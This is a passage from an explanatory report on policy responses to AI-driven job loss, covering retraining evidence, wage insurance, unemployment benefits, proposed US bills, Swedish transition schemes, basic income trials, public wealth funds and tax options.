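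The typical participant was also a low-paid or unemployed adult, often young, unlike a 58-year-old secretary who has spent 30 years in one office. The largest gains in WorkAdvance came from Per Scholas, a New York programme that trains people for computer support jobs, and AI can now do much of that work. Project QUEST in San Antonio may be a better model for displaced clerks. It mostly trains people for health care jobs, and its participants still showed earnings gains eleven years after enrolling.

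### Retraining people from AI-exposed jobs

The one large study of this question, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey, Ni and Pilossoph, 2025), examined 1.6 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023. It compared trainees with similar jobseekers who had received only help with their job search.

People from highly exposed occupations gained from training, though about 25 percent less than people from occupations with low exposure. Exposed workers who trained for jobs that use a lot of AI gained 29 percent less than those who took more general courses, which is a reason to doubt the common advice that clerks should learn to work with AI. Most of the gains came in the last few years of the data, when employers were very short of staff, and they might be smaller in a weak job market. The comparison relies on matching, so it has the same weakness as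 the official trade evaluation.

Similarly, Goldman found that people who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing a job to technology had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over ten years and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. The extra wage growth is about a fifth of the gap between these workers and people who never lost a job. More determined workers may have been more likely to sign up, so the courses may not explain the whole difference.

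Which course a worker chooses matters as much as the decision to train. A customer service representative who retrains as a nursing assistant enters a growing occupation but takes a pay cut of about $3,900 a year, based on average pay in the two jobs. Licensed practical nurses earn more than $60,000 a year after roughly a year of training, but she may not have enough money to live on for that year.

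### Topping up a lower wage

Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, wage insurance covered half the gap between a displaced worker's old and new pay for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Workers had to be at least 50 and earn no more than $50,000 in the new job.

The clerk who earned $46,000 can start now as a receptionist on $36,000 or wait six months for a job that pays $42,000. If she waits, her old employer's state will pay her $10,000 in unemployment benefits. The salaries and benefit are invented, but the insurance formula is real.

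| Over two years | Takes $36,000 job now | Waits for $42,000 job |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $72,000 | $63,000 |
| Unemployment benefit | $0 | $10,000 |
| Total without wage insurance | $72,000 | $73,000 |
| Wage insurance | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Total with wage insurance | $82,000 | $76,000 |

Without the insurance, she is slightly better off waiting. With it, she is $6,000 better off starting work now, and the state does not have to pay her benefit. But the payments stop after two years, and she may then be left earning $6,000 a year less than the other job would have paid.

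Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) tested which effect is larger in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*. They used Census Bureau earnings records to compare workers just old enough for the insurance with workers just too young. Those who qualified were about 10 percentage points more likely to have a job over the next two years. They also had higher total earnings in the long run, mostly because they spent less time out of work. The insurance paid for itself, because the government spent less on unemployment benefits and collected more tax.

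This is strong evidence for workers of about 50 whose factories had closed, but weaker evidence for a 30-year-old from a call centre. An earlier Canadian trial, the Earnings Supplement Project, was more generous, covering 75 percent of the loss for up to two years if people found full-time work within six months. It raised full-time employment by only about 4 percentage points, and about one person in five ever received a payment. Some workers may have hoped for a job as good as the old one, and others may have had no offers. A wage top-up would not help the 52-year-old assembly worker in rural Tennessee described in Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) until an employer nearby was hiring.

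### Longer and larger unemployment benefits

American unemployment insurance varies widely by state. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a brief from the Washington research centre Equitable Growth, reports that most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12 and Massachusetts goes up to 30. Florida has long capped the payment at $275 a week, so the clerk on $46,000 could collect at most $3,300 there. In Massachusetts, which replaces about half of earlier pay, she could get $442 a week, or about $13,300 over 30 weeks.

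Generous benefits do lead people to take longer to find work, which is the usual objection to them, but the effect is modest. In Germany the maximum length of benefits used to rise at certain ages, so Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2012) could compare people just above and just below those ages. Six more months of possible benefits kept people out of work for about one month longer on average. According to Equitable Growth, Californian records for 2000 to 2020 also show that benefits did little to discourage people from finding work.

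The evidence is mixed on whether extra time leads to a better job, as supporters argue. Nekoei and Weber (2017) found that in Austria, nine more weeks of benefits raised pay in the next job by about 0.5 percent, while the German researchers later found slightly lower pay. Equitable Growth reports that after North Carolina cut the amount and length of its benefits in 2013, workers there took lower-paid jobs that were a worse match for them. Longer benefits probably have little effect on the lasting drop in earnings after a job loss.

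Unemployment benefits reliably let people keep paying for food and rent. Ganong and Noel (2019) used bank records to follow American households through unemployment. Spending fell by about 6 percent when the job ended, then by another 12 percent in the month when benefits ran out, although families had known the date for months. People who can't save for an expected loss of income would also struggle to pay for a year of nursing school.

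### Who gets nothing

Fewer than 30 percent of unemployed Americans received unemployment insurance in 2023, according to *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*, from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for low-wage workers. Some of the others had used up their weeks of benefits, and some were excluded by the rules. Many never applied, because the forms are complicated or they wrongly assumed they didn't qualify.

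Self-employed and gig workers are the largest group excluded from unemployment insurance. Employers pay for the insurance through a payroll tax, as Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* explains, and a ride-hailing driver normally has no employer. A driver who waits longer between trips because of robotaxis also has not legally lost a job.

Part-time workers often earn too little over the previous year to qualify for unemployment insurance, and some states refuse people who are looking only for part-time work. School leavers have no work record. AI has so far seemed to reduce hiring more than cause layoffs, which means the people it affects first are among those the program was never meant to cover.

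Federal law has a special rule for farms, requiring them to pay into unemployment insurance only if they have a payroll of at least $20,000 in a quarter or employ ten or more people in 20 different weeks. Workers on small farms can therefore be left without coverage. Regular unemployment insurance also requires claimants in every state to have permission to work, which about four in ten hired crop workers lack. States can use their own money to help undocumented workers, as New York did in 2021 when it paid up to $15,600 each to people excluded from pandemic aid.

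Coverage grew quickly during the pandemic. When Congress temporarily extended unemployment benefits to self-employed and gig workers in 2020, the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose as high as 88 percent, Equitable Growth reports. The share was 90 percent in California and 25 percent in Florida.

### The plans in Washington

Members of Congress have introduced bills on AI and job loss in 2026, many focused on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The most detailed bill on benefits comes from Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat.

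The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to pay benefits for at least 26 weeks and to replace at least 75 percent of earnings in the worker's best recent quarter. States could cap benefits, but at no less than two-thirds of the state's average wage. The Florida clerk would get $663 a week, for a total of up to about $17,200, which is five times the total she can get now. States would have until January 2028 to comply.

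The bill also covers lost hours, which matter more in shops than layoffs do. A cashier who earns $16 an hour for 30 hours a week makes $480, and her full weekly benefit would be $360. If self-checkout cuts her to 20 hours, she earns $320. The state would have to disregard $120 of those earnings, a third of her full benefit, but could deduct the other $200 from the $360. She would receive $160, bringing her total back to $480. If the shop cuts her to 25 hours instead, she earns $400. Because that is more than the full benefit, she would get no benefit under the minimum rules, leaving her with $80 a week less than a colleague who lost twice as many hours. A state could close this gap by paying more than the minimum.

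People outside the unemployment insurance system would get a jobseeker's allowance. Senator Bennet (2025), a co-sponsor, said the same allowance in an earlier bill would be open to self-employed people and new entrants to the workforce and would pay $250 a week. For gig workers and school leavers, this would be a bigger change than any rise in the regular benefit.

A third part of the bill, Transition Wages, would support people who study after AI displaces them. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports up to 26 additional weeks of support and cites a report that income support could last as long as two years. Support of that length fits the trade evidence, in which people gave up about $10,000 to train before they gained anything. The bill would also test tuition assistance, whose value would depend on the courses people chose.

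Regular benefits would last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. This trigger suits a recession, but job losses from AI might never set it off. If all 6.1 million Americans in the occupations with high exposure and low capacity to adapt lost their jobs at once, and none found another, unemployment would rise from 4.1 to about 7.7 percent.

The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a separate draft, meant to help pay for the benefits bill, that would place an excise tax on data centre operators and end several of their tax breaks. Blake thinks the benefits bill is unlikely to pass a committee that Republicans control. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

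Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, also wants the AI industry to pay. His Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax it to finance an AI Horizon Fund, which would pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. The trials of sectoral training support the paid work most clearly, since they also combined a recognised certificate with a route to an employer. Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes supporters including the head of the Teamsters union, who welcomes the role the bill gives workers in decisions about AI. Taxing AI companies has one advantage over the payroll tax that funds unemployment insurance, which makes it slightly more expensive to employ people.

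Robert Litan, an economist writing for Brookings, sets out costs for another approach in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Litan has long argued for insuring displaced workers' wages. In 2001 he and Lori Kletzer proposed paying half of the lost wage for up to two years, much like the scheme for older workers displaced by trade that Hyman, Kovak and Leive later found to pay for itself. The cost of a scheme for all ages would be harder to predict from that result, because younger people find jobs faster anyway and the government would pay many of them for taking jobs they would have taken without it. The centrist think tank Third Way begins its *AI Disruption Plan* with training instead, arguing that skills are the best defence against new technology.

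Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues for acting now despite uncertainty about AI, because better support would help workers today. The centre's earlier briefs favour federal minimum standards, benefit extensions that start automatically when unemployment jumps, and an allowance for people with no work record. They also suggest reconnecting benefits with the public employment service, which is consistent with the finding that one-to-one help from staff raised earnings but training money did not. The centre acknowledges that even a reformed system would fall short if AI restructured the whole labour market.

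In *Resilient by Design*, Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes an insurance scheme for workers displaced by AI that would provide longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. Marinescu also proposes an income guarantee in case joblessness becomes large and permanent.

Michael Solon and the former Republican senator Phil Gramm oppose such safety nets altogether, arguing in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that they have failed before and could idle millions of workers. The official trade evaluation and the 37 percent figure support the claim of past failure for poorly chosen training. The evidence on idleness is weaker, given the German result of one extra month, and wage insurance pays only people who are working.

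### Sweden's transition agreements

In Sweden, employers and unions provide much of the support for people between jobs. Their collective agreements set up job security councils, the first in 1974, which employers fund with a small percentage of payroll. When a company announces redundancies, the council assigns each affected worker an adviser, often before the last day at work. The adviser helps with job applications and may pay for a short course. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, more than four in five displaced Swedes were back in work within a year.

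That figure doesn't measure how much the councils achieved, because Sweden had a strong job market and many of these people would have found work quickly anyway. Starting help early is still sensible. American workers usually get no help until they have lost their jobs and filed a claim.

Since 2022 the Swedish state has also paid for longer study. Adults who have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years can get up to 80 percent of their pay, subject to a cap, for up to 44 weeks of full-time courses. They don't have to be unemployed first, so a receptionist who expects software to take over her work can leave for a nursing course before she loses her job. None of the American benefits described here would allow this. So many people applied that the agency handling the applications was overwhelmed.

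Sweden's unions also have close ties to the funds that pay unemployment benefits, which gives workers a reason to join a union. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes a similar system for the United States, with unions running both unemployment benefits and retraining. American unions represent very few private-sector workers, so they would be starting from a low base.

### Whether help should depend on the cause

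A scheme for people displaced by AI has to decide who qualifies. Trade Adjustment Assistance faced the same problem, and its investigators reached different decisions about similar groups of workers. Hyman could measure the effect of retraining only because of this inconsistency, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the program. Some workers gained $50,000 because their investigator was lenient, while similar workers got nothing because theirs was strict.

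AI would be harder to identify as the cause of a layoff than imports, which an investigator can count. When a bank closes a call centre, the reasons may include a chatbot, a cheaper supplier in Manila and falling sales, and the bank can choose which one to mention. If companies had to pay more tax for AI layoffs, they would have a reason to name another cause, while their workers would have a reason to insist on AI. People whom an employer never hired could not petition, because they were not laid off.

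The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, calls in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* for a safety net that protects people who lose a job "for any reason". People still have to pay rent whether they lost their job to automation or to their employer's bankruptcy. A general scheme can also start before economists agree on how much displacement AI is causing, and it would still help other unemployed people if AI turns out to displace very few workers.

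The main argument for targeting is that two years of income support would cost far more for everyone who loses a job than for a smaller group. Goldman's figures also suggest that people displaced by technology lose more than other people who lose their jobs. Voters may be more willing to accept a tax on AI companies if the money goes to people those companies have affected.

Some of this is possible without asking why each person lost their job. The government could offer longer training support to anyone from an occupation whose employment has fallen by, say, 10 percent in three years. A laid-off data-entry clerk would then qualify automatically, even if her employer went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI. The rule would miss school leavers who never got such a job, unless it covered people with no work record, as the jobseeker's allowance does.

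## Cash payments, public funds and taxes

Unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance work best when a displaced worker can find another job. If AI left a country with too few jobs, people would need an income that doesn't come from an employer. A government could pay it in cash, give people shares that earn dividends, or provide more free services. Researchers have tested cash in dozens of trials, but most plans to share ownership of AI companies have not been put into practice.

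### Cash trials in rich countries

The most informative American trial gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month, with no conditions, for three years from November 2020 to October 2023. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compares them with 2,000 people randomly assigned to receive $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, lived in Illinois or Texas, and had low household incomes, averaging about $29,900. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped pay for the trial.

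The money led people to work slightly less. The share of participants in the labour market fell by 4.1 percentage points, and working time fell by one to two hours a week. Participants' partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar of the payments, the household earned 28 cents less, so it was still 72 cents better off. Participants spent most of the extra time on leisure. Spells out of work lasted nearly a month longer, but the longer searches did not lead to better jobs, and the results rule out a pay gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Participants reported greater well-being in the first year but not in the second or third.

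Recipients of basic income were hardly more likely to start a business, although supporters often expect this effect. They did become more interested in starting one and more willing to take financial risks. According to an earlier version of the paper by Vivalt and colleagues, the data are consistent with an increase of at most 2.6 percentage points in the share who started a business. The effect seemed to grow over time, so a longer trial might find a larger one. The new businesses were small, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine in an apartment block.

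Other American trials had more encouraging employment results on average, but the largest did not. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, collected 122 pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and allocated $481 million to about 41,000 people. Thirty of the pilots used a lottery and published results on employment, which rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. In the four with at least 500 recipients, it fell by an average of 3.2 points. Half of the 30 pilots had 151 recipients or fewer, so chance could easily obscure a small effect.

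Many participants also stopped answering surveys. The pilots that reported their dropout rates lost 37 percent of participants on average, and one in Los Angeles, with 3,202 recipients, lost 55 percent. If people with new jobs are too busy to reply, the surveys will miss them. Vivalt and colleagues kept 96 percent of participants through the final survey and also had official earnings records for most of them, so their estimate deserves more weight than the average of the small pilots.

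*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a German trial of payments of €1,200 a month for three years. The roughly 120 recipients, all living alone, worked about as many hours as the comparison group. With so few recipients, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the American one.

### A basic income for whole villages in Kenya

A trial in rural Kenya comes closer to a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, because it pays every adult in a village. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023, *Universal Basic Income*) randomly divided 295 villages into four groups. The charity GiveDirectly makes the payments, and two of the researchers are unpaid directors of the charity.

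| Number of villages | What each adult receives |
|---|---|
| 44 | $0.75 a day for 12 years |
| 80 | $0.75 a day for two years |
| 71 | About $500 at the start |
| 100 | Nothing |

The available results come from surveys about two years after payments began in 2018, when all three paid groups had received roughly the same amount. Villages with the 12-year payments had 25 percent more businesses outside farming than villages without payments, and the net revenue of such businesses nearly doubled. Most of the growth was in shops. Adults worked as many hours as before, but fewer as hired farm workers and more for themselves. Wages in farming and construction rose, and workers from outside the villages seem to have filled the jobs that villagers left. Reports of depression also fell.

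The $500 payment helped businesses about as much as the 12-year payments did, but the two-year payments helped noticeably less. Banerjee and colleagues explain the difference by the cost of starting a business. Suppose a woman needs $400 of stock to open a shop and can save half of her $0.75 a day. She needs almost three years to save enough, but the two-year payments stop before then. The $500 covers the stock at once. People in the 12-year villages also saved far more through savings clubs, whose members take turns receiving the money everyone pays in.

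Cash probably had a larger effect on business in Kenya than in the United States for two reasons. A Kenyan villager can open a shop with a few hundred dollars, and the wage work she gives up is mostly poorly paid farm labour. A worker in Chicago would need more money to start a business and would give up a better-paid job. The Kenyan payments also went to whole villages, so new shops had customers with money to spend. The American recipients were scattered across 19 counties, so their spending brought little extra business to any one neighbourhood.

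### Alaska's yearly dividend

Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 from a state fund built on oil revenue. The dividend is around $2,000 a person, or about $3,900 for an average household, according to *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?* (Peck, 2023). Because the whole state gets the money, researchers can detect effects on local employers that a trial with scattered recipients would miss.

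*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before it began paying residents a yearly dividend. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but it raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points, a 17 percent increase. One explanation is that some people work less because of the money, while residents' extra spending creates jobs for others. Consistent with this, businesses that sell mainly to local customers did better than those that sell elsewhere. The results don't show whether the dividend helps people start businesses.

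### What cash would do if jobs were scarce

None of these studies tests an economy short of jobs. The American trial took place while low-paid workers' wages were rising quickly, so people who wanted a job had a good chance of finding one. Alaska's dividend is about 6 percent of a typical cashier's full-time pay, so hardly anyone could live on it. The Kenyan villages had few good wage jobs, but their residents could become traders because their neighbours were also receiving money from donors.

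A shortage of jobs would also change what the results mean. If ten people want each opening, a recipient who quits makes room for somebody else. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that policymakers might then care little if fewer people look for work.

Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying everyone $15,000 a year, slightly less than the official poverty line for a single person, would cost the United States more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. Donors paid for the cash trials, but taxpayers would have to fund a national scheme, and higher taxes could lead them to work or invest less. Redirecting existing benefits would lower the cost, but it would take money from disabled people, pensioners and poor families and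 give it to people with less need.

Many people also want a job for reasons other than money. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67 percent said a future in which most people had no traditional job would be mostly bad. When asked how people should get an income in that future, 39 percent chose public jobs for anyone who wants one and 31 percent chose a monthly payment to every adult.

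Dynan and colleagues think that caring for children and older people would suit a public jobs programme better than building roads, which now needs skilled workers and expensive machines. Many older people will want care they can't afford, so the new jobs need not replace private ones. Three million jobs at the $36,120 average pay of a home carer would cost about $108 billion a year in wages, around a fiftieth of the cost of the basic income. But some displaced lorry drivers would not make good carers, and the programme would do nothing for people who can't work.

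### Who controls the capital

Cash payments don't change who owns companies. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares how much control citizens would have over the capital under the main plans for a future in which machines do most work. Trammell also co-wrote the essay with Patel on how such a future could concentrate wealth.

| Plan | What a person receives | Who controls the shares |
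|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Private owners, whom the government can tax and regulate |
| Public wealth fund | Cash or services paid for by the fund's returns | The government, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares and their dividends | Each citizen, perhaps with limits on selling |

The case for control starts from the idea that workers gained political power partly because employers needed them. Workers could strike, and governments had reason to listen. If companies no longer need workers, a legislature could cut a basic income and recipients would have little bargaining power. At the far end of their scale, Trammell and Ho imagine each citizen having a switch that can shut down some piece of equipment, as a strike can today. They acknowledge that this would carry immense risks.

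They also consider the argument too pessimistic. Rich countries already pay pensions and disability benefits to people whose labour employers don't value much, and voters have kept those payments going for generations. Someone who receives cash can also buy shares with it.

There are still reasons for a government to provide shares directly. People may save too little, particularly if they are used to living on wages. Wide share ownership also makes it harder for a few owners to dominate politics. Because this benefits even people who own no shares, individuals left to themselves will buy too few. A large fund can also invest in private companies that aren't open to small savers.

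A government can still cut the payments from a public fund. After oil prices collapsed, Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the dividend in 2016, and the state's highest court upheld the cut the next year. Taking back shares that people already own would be harder.

### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would create a public wealth fund. A $7 trillion fund that paid out 5 percent a year would distribute $350 billion annually, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million Americans and $4,100 for a family of four.

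The dividend would replace 2.5 percent of the displaced warehouse worker's old wage of $41,600 and cover less than a tenth of her first-year loss. The fund would have to be about 40 times as large to pay everyone her old wage. If the $350 billion went only to displaced workers, it could replace the full pay of 8.4 million people who earned what she did. But the government would then have to decide who counts as displaced, the problem that made Trade Adjustment Assistance inconsistent.

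The payout rate may also be too high. Norway aims to spend about 3 percent of its oil fund a year on average, so that the fund lasts. The same rule would cut the American dividend to about $610.

How the government gets the shares matters even more. If it borrowed the $7 trillion at 4.5 percent interest, it would owe $315 billion a year. That would leave $35 billion of the payout, or about $100 a person, and taxpayers would bear the loss if share prices fell. The government could instead tax companies by requiring them to hand over some of their shares. Dynan and colleagues cite a proposal for a one-time tax of this kind on generative AI companies. The shares would cost taxpayers nothing, but investors might expect the tax to be repeated and put their money elsewhere. Officials would also have to decide which companies count as AI companies.

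Owning a large part of the economy would also give the government influence over companies. Supporters might want the fund to vote for safer workplaces, while others fear that officials would use it to reward friends. Requiring the fund to track the market would limit some of this influence, although a later government could change that rule.

If the same $7 trillion went into individual accounts, each person would have about $20,500 in shares. If the warehouse worker could sell hers when she lost her job, she could replace half a year's pay, but she would get no dividends in later years. If the law stopped her from selling before retirement, the shares wouldn't help her pay the rent while she was unemployed. As a compromise, Dynan and colleagues suggest letting people withdraw money after certain events, which could include losing a job.

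### Plans from the AI companies and the White House

AI companies have offered similar ideas. In 2021 Altman proposed that large companies contribute shares worth 2.5 percent of their value each year to an American equity fund. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. Anthropic's list of policy options from October 2025 includes public funds holding AI shares and taxes on AI use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that governments might take 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model. He has also told billionaires that, unless they support well-designed progressive taxes, they will "get a bad version designed by a mob", according to Dynan and colleagues.

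A 3 percent tax on AI companies' revenue would raise little at first. On revenue of $200 billion a year, it would bring in $6 billion, or about $18 for each American. It would become important only if revenue grew to several trillion dollars a year.

The Trump administration's closest equivalent is a small form of basic capital for children. Under a law signed in July 2025, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. Parents can add up to $5,000 a year, so children of well-off families will probably end up with much more. The accounts do not help a 45-year-old cashier who loses her job. In August 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, but citizens benefit from the stake only if the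 government spends the gains on them.

Senator Kelly's bill would also tax the AI industry, but it would not pay dividends.

### Four scenarios for the US budget

Economic growth from AI could help pay for such plans. Dynan and colleagues estimate how much AI would change the federal debt over 30 years under current law. They start from Congressional Budget Office projections that the debt will rise from 101 percent of national output in 2026 to 175 percent at the end of that period. They then add four possible effects of AI, without saying how likely each one is. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

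| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years (% of output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 136 |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126 |
| Jobs disappear and others appear | 0.5 points | Unemployment 1 point higher, share of adults in the labour force 1 point lower | The richest fifth | 126 |
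| Capital owners win | 1 point | Unemployment 2 points higher, share of adults in the labour force 4 points lower | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 126 |

In the first scenario, faster growth makes the economy 16 percent larger after 30 years. Debt relative to output is 39 percentage points lower than in the original projection, and 30 of those points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions for people who have already retired, for example, rise with prices rather than wages, so pensioners fall behind workers. Congress has usually kept most kinds of spending roughly stable relative to output. If it did so again, much of the improvement would disappear.

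More inequality improves the budget outlook because richer people pay higher tax rates. The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. In the third scenario, about 3 million people would be out of work because of AI at any one time, more than the 1.5 to 2 million factory jobs that the United States lost to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007. This scenario has the same effect on debt as the second because Dynan and colleagues assume that the remaining workers make up for the lost labour, perhaps by working longer. If they did not, output would be lower and the debt higher.

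The fourth scenario is the closest to what pessimists fear. The economy is 35 percent larger after 30 years, but workers who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI, and those who lose them are probably worse off. The debt falls no further than in the second scenario, even though the extra growth is twice as large, because the government taxes capital more lightly than wages. Dynan and colleagues estimate that it would collect about 15 percent of the extra capital income. If the gains went to both wages and capital and the government collected 25.9 percent, the debt would be 81 percent of output, which is 94 points lower than projected and below today's level.

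In today's economy of about $33 trillion, an extra 35 percent of output would be about $11.6 trillion a year. A 15 percent tax on this extra output would raise about $5,000 a person each year, and a 25.9 percent tax about $8,800. Both amounts are much more than the $7 trillion fund would pay but far less than a full-time wage, and the government would have other uses for the money.

Dynan and colleagues see a risk in waiting until the effects are clear. If income moves to a small group of owners, those owners will have more power to block taxes later. The government could start a small fund now and enlarge it if needed, or pass a law to start buying stock once capital's share of income rises above a set level. A trigger based on capital's share could take effect even if unemployment stayed low, unlike the trigger for longer benefits in Senator Wyden's bill.

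### From taxing wages to taxing spending and capital

Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what would replace it if machines became able to do nearly all valuable work. Higher tax rates on wages would not be enough, because the tax applies to a shrinking part of the economy and people work less when they keep less of their pay. In their model, the most that a wage tax can raise is

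highest revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + e × s)

where s is labour's share of income and e is the percentage by which people increase their hours when take-home pay rises by 1 percent. With e at 0.5, an assumption for illustration, the limits are:

| Labour's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Highest revenue (% of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

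American governments now collect about 25 percent of output in taxes of all kinds. If labour's share of output fell below about 29 percent, no wage tax could raise that much. Tax revenue in dollars might still grow if AI made the economy much larger, but it would be a smaller share of output.

Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxes on consumption, such as a value-added tax, which many countries charge on most sales. People pay it when they spend money, whether it came from a job, a dividend or an inheritance. A constant 25 percent tax on purchases has the same effect as taking 20 percent of all wages and of the wealth people already have, since $100 then covers $80 of goods and $20 of tax. Unlike a tax on profits, it does not discourage saving, because money spent next year faces the same rate as money spent today.

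Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so a consumption tax on its own weighs most heavily on them. The government can correct this by returning the revenue to all households in equal payments. Suppose nine households each spend $35,000 a year, including a 25 percent tax, and a tenth household spends $350,000. The nine pay $7,000 each in tax and the tenth pays $70,000, for a total of $133,000. If the government divides this equally, each household gets $13,300, so each of the nine gains $6,300. The payments will be smaller if the revenue also has to replace lost wage taxes.

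Even this tax would fail if the owners of AI spent little of what they earned. Korinek and Lockwood describe a possible later stage in which AI systems own most capital, or a few owners already have everything they want to buy, and nearly all profits go into more machines. Governments would then have to tax the capital itself and decide how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent a year. Under another plausible set of assumptions, it is about 11 percent. The model is therefore a poor guide to the exact rate, and today's economy is still far from this stage.

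They would avoid taxing the ordinary return on investment before then because it would discourage useful investment. A tax on profits beyond what an investor needs is different, because the owner of a city plot, or a company with no rivals, would carry on even if the government took much of the excess. Such a tax would also suit an AI industry with a few dominant companies. But a high profit may be a reward for taking a risk that could have failed, and tax officials can't easily tell that reward from excess profit.

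Dynan and colleagues are less definite. They also list options that would not require a new tax system, such as higher corporate and top income tax rates and an end to the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited. However, companies and investors can move abroad, so a country that acts alone would collect less than it expected.

### Taxes on robots and AI use

A robot tax could raise money for people displaced by automation. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between taxing the machines businesses use and taxing the services those machines provide to consumers. Taxing a hotel for each cleaning robot discourages investment, while taxing a household's purchase of a robot cleaning service is an ordinary tax on consumption. They would apply the same distinction to AI by taxing a person's chatbot subscription but exempting a bakery that uses AI to plan its deliveries.

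Even a fairly high tax might save few jobs. The floor-cleaning robot in the earlier example pays for itself in the United States if it replaces 2.5 hours of cleaning a day. A 20 percent tax on the purchase adds $10,000, or $2,000 a year over the robot's life, which raises the break-even point to 2.7 hours. The airport that replaces 12 hours a day would still buy it. A tax high enough to stop the airport from buying the robot would protect its cleaners but raise almost no money, because almost nobody would buy one.

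Korinek and Lockwood accept that robot taxes could also steer companies towards tools that help workers, as Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want. That works only while people still have skills for machines to complement. Governments could also favour workers over machines by cutting taxes on wages. Dynan and colleagues note that abolishing American payroll taxes would make employing people about 15 percent cheaper, but workers see those taxes as the way they earn their pensions, and the government would have to replace the revenue.

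### Countries with no AI companies to tax

Most countries have no large AI company, so a tax on AI profits or data centres would bring them little. They can still tax the AI subscriptions their residents buy. A 16 percent tax on a $20 monthly subscription raises $3.20. In a country of 50 million people with a million subscribers, that is about $38 million a year, or less than a dollar a person. Local customers would probably pay most of the tax through higher prices, so it would do little to share the foreign owners' profits.

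Taxes aimed at foreign technology companies can also provoke retaliation. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on the revenue of large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Owning shares avoids this problem because, as Trammell and Ho point out, shareholders receive their dividends wherever a company is based or moves to. Norway's fund already holds shares in thousands of foreign companies, including the American technology giants, and Norwegians benefit through their public services. A poor country would find it hard to copy this. To pay 50 million people $100 a year from a 4 percent return, it would need a fund of $125 billion, roughly Kenya's annual GDP.

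Countries that sell services abroad face the hardest version of the problem. When an American bank pays a call centre in Manila, the Philippines can tax the agents' wages and spending. If the bank switched to software, the Philippines would lose both the jobs and the tax revenue. It could not recover the revenue through a consumption tax or a robot tax, because the software and the customers would both be in the United States.
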